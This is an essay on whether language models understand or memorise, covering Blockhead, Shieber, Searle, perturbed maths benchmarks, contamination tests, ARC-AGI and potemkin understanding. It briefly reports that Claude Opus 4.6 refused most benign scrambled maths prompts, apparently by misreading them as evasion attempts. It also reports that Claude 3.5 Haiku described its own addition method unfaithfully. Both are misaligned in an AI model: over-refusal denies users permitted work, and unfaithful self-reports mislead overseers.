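Beckmann and Queloz point out that people who think language models only match patterns in text are in effect treating them as approximations of Blockhead. So it matters how closely a real machine could approximate Blockhead.

Block considered the objection that the table would be impossibly large. He cited an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words, guessed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's test, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He replied that a definition of intelligence fails if an unintelligent machine could satisfy it even in principle. This is a good answer to someone defending the definition, but someone testing a real system can ignore machines too large to exist.

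Even a much shorter test makes the table impossible. Suppose the judge types 200 words, and ten different words could sensibly come next at each point. The judge could type 10²⁰⁰ different sequences, and the table needs an entry for each.

| Quantity | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Entries needed for 200 words from the judge | 10²⁰⁰ |
| Atoms in the observable universe | 10⁸⁰ |
| Bits that a network with a trillion parameters could store, at 3.6 bits per parameter | 3.6 × 10¹² |

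Even if every atom in the universe stored one entry, the table would have only one in 10¹²⁰ of the entries it needs. A partial table can't supply the missing entries. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, which can't be used to look up 13 × 12.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) measures this wastefulness with a score. For a lookup table, the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, divided by the table's size in bits. A table with 1,024 entries of ten bits each scores 10 ÷ 10,240, or about 0.001. A table for every 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and score practically zero. Calculating the score requires knowing how much the system stores, which supports Block's view that replies alone aren't enough.

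### Shieber's reply

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition should require sensible replies without an explosion in the resources needed. Block answered that this concedes his point, because it puts a condition on what happens inside the machine. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber argued in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that a judge can check this condition from the outside.

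A judge sees only a sample of the machine's replies, and a small table could happen to contain exactly those. Shieber compares the problem to estimating the size of a red patch on a dartboard by throwing darts at random. If 75 out of 100 darts land in the patch, it very probably covers more than half the board. In the same way, suppose a machine replies sensibly to more than three quarters of k randomly chosen series of questions. If it could really handle fewer than half of all possible series, the probability of such a good result would be less than:

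e^(−k/16)

For 100 series that is about one in 500, and for 1,000 it is about one in 10²⁷. So the judge can conclude that the machine would cope with at least half of all the series it might have been given. A table covering that many series needs almost as much space as a complete one.

Shieber then calculates how long a test has to be before no such table could exist:

length in words ≈ log₂(storage in bits) ÷ bits per word

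He generously allows 10²⁰⁰ bits for the entire universe and takes English to carry about five bits per word. On these figures, a test of about 140 words, less than a minute of talk, is enough to rule out a lookup table. Since every extra word multiplies the number of entries, a bad estimate of the universe's capacity hardly matters. Even with 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the test would need only about 800 words.

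*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) takes into account that the machine can't use an entry stored too far away for a signal to arrive in time. This cuts the longest conversation it could handle to about 27 seconds. A machine with a radius of one mile and a realistic storage density would last 5.6 seconds. By the same formula, a network that can store 3.6 trillion bits would run out of entries after about eight words.

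Shieber accepts that Blockhead is logically possible. He claims only that Block's argument fails against machines that could exist, and that seems right. But his calculation assumes that the judge chooses at random from everything anyone could type. Real judges and examiners tend to ask about familiar things. Those questions are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and a network could store the answers to many of them.

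Shieber also warns that a transcript is convincing only to the judge who chose the questions. A demonstrator who knows which topics the machine handles well can stick to those, and a reader can't tell. So an impressive conversation posted online is much weaker evidence for its readers than it is for someone who made up the questions on the spot.

### What fits into a small machine

The count rules out a table with an entry for every conversation, but showing that a system isn't such a table is only weak evidence that it understands. Block suggested a hybrid of a few stored trees and a bag of tricks like those in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. Told "My father is afraid of everybody", ELIZA could reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" That reply works for almost any sentence containing the word "father", so one short rule replaces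 an endless list of entries. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. People who set out to test ELIZA were seldom fooled for long, but they caught it by its bad replies rather than by any lack of storage.

Counting whole conversations also exaggerates how much a machine has to store. A machine that stores answers to a million common questions and ignores everything said earlier can get through 10⁶⁰ different ten-question conversations, because it reuses the same answers in every one. A language model can save more space by rewording its answer to a similar question, or by using local rules like those of the taxi network that found good routes without a coherent map. A patchwork of such approximate memories and rules could be compact enough to exist.

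A judge can make such a patchwork less likely by asking questions whose answers depend on many details at once. For example, the judge might seat ten named people around a table, make five swaps of two people each, and ask who is now in the first chair. There are 3,628,800 ways to seat the people and 45 possible choices for each swap, which gives about 670 trillion versions of the puzzle. Storing an answer to each would take roughly 600 times the capacity of the trillion-parameter network. A system that correctly answers randomly chosen versions must be working the answers out.

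Even then, the judge wouldn't know how the system got its answer. It might update the whole seating plan after every swap, or work backwards from the last swap, following only the person in the first chair. The second method gives the right answer without representing the full seating plan.

### Skill-Mix

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) applied a similar count to writing. They listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly uncommon topics, such as sewing. For each task they drew k skills and a topic at random, and asked a model to write a short text on that topic showing all k skills. The text could have at most k − 1 sentences, so the model couldn't write one stock sentence per skill.

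One task asked for three sentences about duelling that showed a metaphor, a self-serving bias, a statistical syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4, the best model the researchers tested, had a duellist call the fight a "dance with steel", say that winning was as certain as an object falling, and blame any defeat on uneven ground. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to do tasks of this size.

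In the strictest version, they dropped the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for any skill the text named. The table shows how often the best of a model's three attempts got full marks.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 22% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

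With the remaining 84 skills, there are about three billion ways to choose five skills and a topic. To estimate how many of these combinations GPT-4 could have seen in training, Yu and colleagues used this upper limit:

share of combinations already in the training text ≤ pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

Here pₛ is how often an average skill appears in a piece of text (at most 0.0144), pₜ is the same for a topic (0.0022), and L is the number of sentences in the training text (50 billion). The limit is about 7% for five skills and 0.1% for six. GPT-4 succeeded on 12% of the tasks with five skills and 8% of those with six. So even if it had succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its five-skill successes and nearly all of its six-skill successes would have been on new combinations.

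The researchers concluded that GPT-4 had gone beyond being a "stochastic parrot", Emily Bender and colleagues' term for a system that only recombines text from its training data. One weakness of their estimate is that it treats the skills as independent, which they could check only for pairs. A writer who likes one rhetorical device may well use several, in which case more of the combinations would already appear in the training data. OpenAI hadn't released that data, so the researchers substituted a public collection. GPT-4 also graded its own work, although in a small trial the scores of five human graders differed more from each other than their average differed from GPT-4's.

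The result for six skills has a wide margin for error, so it is good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't just reproducing texts that already combined those skills. It doesn't show what each skill consisted of, because a model could have one flexible template for metaphors and another for red herrings, and be good at fitting them together.

A later experiment suggests that models can learn combining skills as a skill in itself. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, trained small models on texts that combined two or three literary and rhetorical skills. They then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and common sense, which the models had practised only one at a time. LLaMA-2 13B's score on tasks with three skills rose from 4% to 37%, compared with 5% after practising only single skills.

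Models don't always manage to combine skills, however. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave open models examples of simple tasks in the prompt and asked them to do a task that combined the simple ones. The examples sometimes made the results worse, because the models struggled to recognise which skills they needed and assemble them correctly.

### Searle's room and the octopus

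Some philosophers wouldn't credit a machine with understanding even if everyone agreed that it had memorised nothing. In 1980 John Searle imagined an English speaker who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in slips of paper with Chinese writing. The English speaker follows the rules, which refer only to the shapes of the characters, and passes back replies that Chinese readers find fluent, without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

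*Representation in large language models* describes Searle's rule book as a lookup table, but his argument doesn't depend on that. The rules could be as short and general as the small network's method of adding by going round circles. Counting arguments can't answer Searle because his target, as *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) notes, was genuine understanding rather than good performance.

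In their 2020 argument, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, although it has never seen anything the messages describe. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. The octopus can manage small talk, but when the other islander meets an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it has nothing useful to suggest.

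The bear example is a prediction about behaviour, and it has held up poorly. Bender and Koller tried a similar request on GPT-2, an early language model, and got useless advice. Today's chatbots give sensible advice, though they were trained on far more text about bears than the octopus could have seen. But Bender and Koller's main claim was that meaning is the link between words and what speakers intend to communicate, and that nobody can learn this link from the words alone. On their view, the islander supplies the meaning even when the octopus's replies work, so better replies can't refute the claim.

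The best-known answer to Searle is that the person is only one part of the system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the person could memorise the rule book and do everything in their head, and would still not understand. Defenders of the answer respond that a person might carry out a process that understands Chinese without sharing its understanding. Others propose connecting the program to cameras and a robot body, but Searle objected that the cameras would only supply more symbols.

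Block also rejects Searle's general conclusion and warns against relying on how absurd such cases feel. He cites a thought experiment by William Lycan in which you shrink to the size of a molecule and stand inside somebody's brain. You might find it absurd that the molecules bouncing around you had anything to do with a person's experience, even though they do.

A different reply is that an internal state's meaning depends on the job it does. Beckmann and Queloz draw on this theory to argue that language models have something like concepts. By this standard, Claude 3 Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge pattern represents the bridge if the model relies on it to write correctly about the bridge. They add that it must be possible to apply a concept wrongly. Some philosophers think training can make this possible too, because it selects internal states for particular effects, and a state can then fail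 to produce the effect it was selected for. A model trained on images as well as text is also in a somewhat different position from the octopus.

These replies are persuasive to people who already think meaning is a matter of function. Someone who agrees with Searle will say that the patterns are just more symbols governed by more rules.

### From behaviour to the best explanation

Behaviour can't prove how a machine works, but it can support some explanations much more strongly than others. In 1976 the philosopher James Moor defended the Turing test as a source of evidence rather than proof. Shieber interprets this as an inference to the best explanation, as when we see a wet street and conclude that it has rained. Douglas Stalker objected that the machine's program explains its behaviour better than intelligence does. But both explanations can be true, since following a program may be how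 the machine is intelligent, so it is more useful to compare different kinds of program.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that tests designed for people rely on assumptions about how people produce their answers. Someone who correctly multiplies random four-digit numbers can almost certainly multiply, because nobody could memorise all 81 million products. A computer could store them in about 270 megabytes, less than many phone apps take up, so the same score is much weaker evidence that a computer can multiply.

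Failed tests need to be interpreted as carefully as passed ones, because a child who misreads the question about Maxi can fail without lacking the ability being tested. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) also argues that particular failures don't show that a model lacks an ability altogether, because abilities come in degrees.

The pattern of successes and failures is more informative than the total score. If a system does well on popular questions and badly on rare ones of equal difficulty, approximate memory is a good explanation. If it handles each part of a problem but fails when the parts affect one another, it may be relying on local rules. If it solves the seating puzzle equally well with common and invented names, and with five swaps or fifty, the best explanation is that it has a general way of following swaps, though it might still be very bad at deciding who should sit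 next to whom.

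## Familiar problems with changed details

The seating puzzle works as a test because no network could store an answer to every version of it. Researchers can build a similar test from questions that a model may well have seen. They change the details that a memorised answer depends on, keep the method that someone who understood the question would use, and compare the model's scores on the original and changed versions.

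In an invented school problem, Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7, so she has 3 × 12 − 7 = 29 left. The table shows four ways to change the problem.

| What changes | New version | Correct answer | Answer from a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Tomasz buys 3 boxes of 12 candles and gives away 7 | 29 | 29, by recalling the original answer |
| Numbers | Maya buys 4 boxes of 15 pencils and gives away 8 | 52 | 29, by recalling the original answer |
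| An irrelevant clause | The original, but 5 of the remaining pencils are a little short | 29 | 24, by subtracting the 5 as well |
| The rule | The original, with every number in base nine | 28 | 29, by working in base ten |

In base nine, the left-hand digit of a two-digit number counts nines, so "12" means eleven. Three boxes then hold thirty-three pencils. After Maya gives away seven, twenty-six remain, which is two nines and eight, or "28".

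Each change reveals a different shortcut. A pupil who remembered only the answer would fail when the numbers changed, but would get the version with the irrelevant clause about short pencils right. A pupil who had learned to turn every number into an operation would cope with new numbers but fail on the short pencils. So a model that fails on irrelevant clauses is probably following a crude rule rather than reciting a stored answer.

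### Sums in base nine

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, concentrated on changed rules. They describe a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under conditions w:

y = f_w(x)

The researchers kept the task the same but changed the conditions it assumes, such as the base used for addition. They reasoned that a model with a general method should do about as well under the new conditions if these are no harder.

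They did this with 11 tasks, including running programs in a version of Python that counts list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. GPT-4 and three other models of the time usually did much worse on the changed versions, though mostly better than chance.

A model might fail only because it hasn't grasped the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question to each task. For addition, they asked which number follows a given one, which shows whether the model carries at the right point. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on this question and on adding two-digit numbers.

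| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| Sum, answer only | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Sum, step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Sum, step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in base 9, which is closer to base 10 but rarer. That suggests familiarity mattered. Wu and colleagues stress that even 16 examples didn't close the gap. But those are a tiny share of the thousands of two-digit sums in base 9, so they can't have supplied the answers. GPT-4 must already have had much of the method and failed to use it without help.

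Wu and colleagues also point out that a changed task may be harder. A musician asked for the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one. A changed task may also be easier than intended, because the models may have seen some of the supposedly unfamiliar conditions in training. Wu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to the new rules given enough time, but they didn't test any people for comparison.

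### New school problems

The standard collection of school arithmetic problems is GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021. Anyone can download it, so later models may have trained on the test questions. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, and kept them private.

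A drop in scores would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the researchers tested both sets on people. People who were shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

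Some of the other models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, while the leading ones barely changed. Models that gave the old test questions a higher probability tended to drop further, which suggests that they had partly memorised those questions. But Phi-2, a small model that dropped by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that its developer kept the test questions out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that Mistral Large was good enough to solve new problems whether or not it had seen the old ones.

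*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, generated 50 versions of each, and tested 25 models on them. Most models did worse on the new versions than on the original problems, though GPT-4o's drop was negligible. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

Scores also varied between versions. For one model, Phi-3.5-mini, the best and worst scores on the 50 sets were about 15 points apart. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this variation a sign of fragile reasoning and say it would be surprising in a schoolchild who understood the mathematics, though they tested no schoolchildren. The variation is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone can produce a spread this large. If a system has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a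 standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart.

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and considerably for o1-preview, one of the strongest models then available. Showing models eight worked solutions to other versions of the same problem hardly helped some of them, though it helped others a lot.

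Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data. The kiwi error fits this conclusion, but school problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so people might subtract the small kiwis as well. Without a human comparison group, we can't tell how much of the drop reflects a reasonable guess about what the question meant. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) adds that such tests don't locate the failure inside the model, and investigates which parts of the model cause it.

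### How newer models do

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. The table shows how three models did on some of them. The scores give more weight to versions that changed the text more.

| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
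| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% |
| Rewording | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% |
| Extra background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% |

Irrelevant sentences still easily distracted GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, but had almost no effect on the other two models, from 2025. The best-known failure from *GSM-Symbolic* had therefore largely disappeared from the better models within about a year. More capable models have since replaced all three.

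Golsefid also made some problems impossible to answer. The three models usually noticed when essential information was missing. But when a problem rested on an impossible premise, they objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer. Phi-4-mini, the weakest model in the study, objected 47% of the time. The three models appear to have calculated without thinking about the situation. However, Golsefid prompted the models to return a number, which may have made them less likely to object.

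*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) used harder problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong school students. The researchers scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or writing the letters up and down the columns of a grid. The mathematics stayed the same, and the prompt usually explained how to undo the scrambling. On average, accuracy fell by only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two smaller open models.

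Claude Opus 4.6's performance dropped by 52%, but it had refused to process most of the scrambled prompts, so the drop is not clear evidence of memorisation. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the prompts as attempts to get round its restrictions.

Longer prompts can also lower scores. In another experiment, Golikov and colleagues put several unrelated problems in one prompt and marked only the last. All five open models did worse on a problem when they had to solve others first. The problem's wording hadn't changed, so the drop can't be evidence that they had memorised it.

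### When a steady score misleads

A steady score can also mislead. Scrambling an AIME problem doesn't change its answer, and the answers are on the web, so a model that unscrambled enough of the text to recognise the problem could recall the answer. Golikov and colleagues' test is therefore good at detecting dependence on the usual layout but poor at detecting memorised answers.

Changing the numbers prevents that kind of recall, but a model could still have learned a separate recipe for each of the 100 templates in *GSM-Symbolic*. It would do well with any numbers and fail on a 101st kind of problem, much as the taxi network failed after a detour. The templates have been public since 2024, and developers can generate as many similar problems for training as they like. Training on many variants can therefore produce the steady score that was supposed to show understanding.

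Success on one set of variants is therefore more convincing if the model also handles a kind of change its developers are unlikely to have trained it on. Block's imaginary machine shows that no finite set of such tests can rule out every shortcut, but each test the model passes makes the remaining shortcuts less plausible.

### Looking for contamination

Nwadike and colleagues distinguish ordinary contamination, where the test questions themselves are in the training data, from task contamination, where the training data contain many other questions of the same type.

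The usual test for verbatim memorisation can also reveal leaked questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) applied it to MATH-500, a public set of maths problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for more than half of them. It often gave the correct answer too, without having seen the whole question. It couldn't complete any problems from a set published after its release.

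This is strong evidence that the model had seen the questions. But Mistral Large's results suggest that a model that has seen a test may still be able to solve new problems. Finding out whether it can requires testing it on problems it hasn't seen.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked for memorisation in eight open models that write and analyse computer code. They used 19 sets of test questions. They gradually reworded the written instructions, or renamed more and more of the variables in a program, at five levels of intensity. They expected performance to collapse suddenly if a model had memorised an item and to decline gradually if it had generalised, so they measured the largest single drop:

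sensitivity = largest value of (score at one level − score at the next level)

Suppose two models both fall from 0.9 to 0.3 over five changes. The sensitivity is 0.6 for a model that loses all 0.6 at a single step, but 0.12 for one that loses 0.12 at each step.

StarCoder, one of the eight models, had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, far above its results on other code-writing tests. This supports the method, because StarCoder's training data included APPS. But the training data also included CodeContest, another of the test sets, and StarCoder's sensitivity there was less unusual.

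Sensitivity was surprisingly low on two datasets that many researchers suspect of contamination. On Defects4J, a collection of real bugs, it was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair tests. On CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws, it was below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues think the models may have generalised from this material. They also suggest that the training data may have contained so many copies of the items that the models could recognise them despite small changes.

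High sensitivity is also ambiguous, since a model that knows too little about a subject may fail after a small change. The measure depends only on drops in performance, so a model that does badly from the start will have low sensitivity. This makes the measure more useful for choosing which results to investigate than for deciding whether a model has memorised a test.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles in 2019 so that memorised knowledge would help as little as possible. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, which differs from puzzle to puzzle, and apply it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, instead uses small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to find out by trial and error how each game works and what the goal is.

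Leading models have improved quickly on these tests. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version in May 2025, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, launched the third version with *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the perfect score, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

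GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores are nearly 30 points apart, so the lower one partly reflects how the test connected the model to the games. A critic who saw only the lower score might have wrongly attributed all the failures to a lack of understanding.

The higher score is hard to explain as recall, because a stored sequence of moves would work only for a game the model had already seen. A player of an unfamiliar game has to try things, notice what happens and change plans. But developers can train a model on thousands of practice games of the same general kind. The model would then have had extensive practice with that type of game, which is task contamination even if no test game has leaked.

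A model that can work out the rules of a game it has never played has generalised, even after such training. People also get better at puzzles by doing puzzles. But the training does affect how broad an ability the result shows. A perfect score would suggest a broad ability to learn unfamiliar rules if the model hadn't practised on similar games, but after a great deal of practice it may show only that the model has learned the habits of ARC-AGI-3's designers, such as which objects tend to matter and what usually counts as winning.

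Chollet thinks intelligence should be measured by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given how much experience it has had. By that measure, two models with the same score would deserve different ratings if one needed a thousand practice games and the other none. Developers rarely publish enough about how they train their models for outsiders to make that comparison. A new test with quite different games would help, at least until developers began training models for it.

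### Marking the working

An exam marker who suspects that a pupil has memorised the answers can ask to see the working. In May 2026, Nwadike and colleagues proposed that researchers similarly judge the steps an AI model writes down as well as its final answer. Researchers would check whether the steps are valid, meaning correct and consistent with each other, and whether they are faithful, meaning that the model actually relied on them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 was valid but not faithful.

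They sort the evidence for reasoning into levels. At level 0, researchers report only whether answers are right. At level 1, they also publish the model's steps, but nobody checks them. At level 2, they check each step, preferably with a program, and report two figures:

step validity rate = average share of correct steps per problem

verified solution rate = share of problems in which every step is correct

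Suppose a model solves ten problems in five steps each, and makes one mistake in each of five problems. Its step validity rate is 90%, but its verified solution rate is 50%. A flawed solution can still end in the right answer, because a later mistake can cancel an earlier one or the model may have recalled the answer, so scoring only final answers can miss these flaws.

Researchers can check faithfulness by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly. In Maya's problem, they might replace "3 × 12 = 36" with "3 × 12 = 38". A model that relies on this step should then answer 31. If it still answers 29, it may have already had the answer and not used the steps it wrote.

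In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted mathematical errors in the intermediate steps. Accuracy fell by 18% on average. It fell by more than half for two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3B, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for the largest Qwen3 model. GPT-4o-mini carried the wrong number through to its final answer without flagging it.

A small drop is difficult to interpret here, because the model may have ignored the steps or may have read them and corrected the mistake. Nwadike and colleagues' measure of faithfulness would treat both as failures, since the planted error didn't change the answer. To distinguish them, one would have to look at what the model wrote next. A model that corrects a mistake usually leaves some sign of it, such as a recalculated product.

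Another proposed test is to limit how much working a model may write and measure its accuracy at each limit. A language model can do only a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it has to spread a long calculation over many tokens. If it gets a long problem right with almost no working, it has probably recalled the answer or found a shortcut. For a short sum such as 36 + 59, an immediate answer is much weaker evidence of either, because the model can work it out before writing anything.

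## Correct definitions that a model cannot apply

GPT-4o could clearly explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When shown its own attempt, it recognised that they didn't rhyme.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that supposedly hid the poverty of the Russian countryside. They think no human would give this combination of answers. This kind of test keeps the concept the same and changes what the model has to do with it, unlike altered-problem tests, which change the details of a question.

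### Why a few questions are enough for people

An exam cannot test a student on every possible poem, so it uses a small sample of questions. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f. It gives each relevant piece of text a 1 if the text is a valid definition or example, and a 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S that nobody with a human misconception would get entirely right. A model has potemkin understanding if:

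f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*

Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only three ways: they think the middle line has eight syllables, that any three-line poem qualifies, or that a haiku must rhyme. Two questions are then enough to catch every human misunderstanding, so they form a keystone. A poem with an eight-syllable middle line catches the first two mistakes, and an unrhymed haiku catches the third. But a model that rejects every haiku about rain could answer both questions correctly. An exam designed for people would be a valid test of models if models could misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do.

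### How often the models failed

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, nine concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often some of them then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly. Guessing would give a 50% error rate for classifying. The published classification rates are twice those in the table because the researchers rescaled them so that guessing scores 1.

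| Model | Classifying examples | Writing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Some of these tasks required more than understanding the concept. The models failed about 71% of the writing tasks in game theory, but only about 16% of those on psychological biases. One game theory task was to invent a game with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players choose at random and nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The model also had to make one player choose the first action with a specified probability, which takes algebra that a student could get wrong even after defining the concept correctly.

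In the classification task for psychological biases, some of the models' apparent errors may have been matters of opinion. The examples were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of three psychologists. The models disagreed with that majority about 35% of the time.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The post's best criticism is that Mancoridis and colleagues tested no people for comparison. Its author still doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time, the rate the post gives for the models. That rate is too low, because the post halves all the error rates when only those for classification had been doubled.

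Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated that a correct definition alone might be too weak a test of understanding, so they also required correct answers to some classification questions. They found that models that met both requirements were only slightly more likely to get ten further questions right. But that is a strict standard, since a student who gets each question right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about a third of the time.

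### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might have a wrong but stable idea of a concept, or apply conflicting ideas at different times. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each one to classify its own answers in a separate conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

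In another test, each model wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and marked the answers. In one of Claude's questions, the grandfather of one person's father was the brother of the grandfather of another person's mother. Claude correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, then marked this answer wrong. On average, the models' marks were wrong by their own standards 31% of the time. o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, at 33% compared with 23%, but each model wrote its own questions, so o3-mini's may have been harder.

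Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Models averaged 0.89 when they wrote a valid example of a concept and then judged it. In another test, a model had to change a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the new question. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13. A low score on this test may reflect clumsy editing, because a model that leaves in a correct option by mistake should not choose "none of the above".

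A model can also be consistent and wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models repeated more of a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This held only across models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical concept didn't predict how often the model made mistakes about it.

These tests don't measure how often newer models fail to apply a concept they can define. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) is more relevant. On several high-school physics and biology topics, scores range from 0.96 to 1.00 for recall and from 0.93 to 0.97 for applied questions. That gap is far smaller than the one in the potemkin study, but answering school science questions is also a much more familiar task than inventing games to order.

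### Facts that work in only one direction

Many philosophers describe understanding as a grasp of connections, so it matters whether a model can connect even the two halves of one fact. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues asked it about the parents of 1,000 celebrities in *The Reversal Curse* (2023), and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents' names, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each.

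People name a celebrity's parents more often than they identify the celebrity as those parents' child, so GPT-4 had probably seen most of these facts in one order. To test this explanation, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". On questions that kept the order of the training sentences, such as who composed the piece, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. On questions that reversed the order, it was right at most 0.1% of the time. When the name had come first in training, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Adding paraphrases, or other facts in both orders, made no difference.

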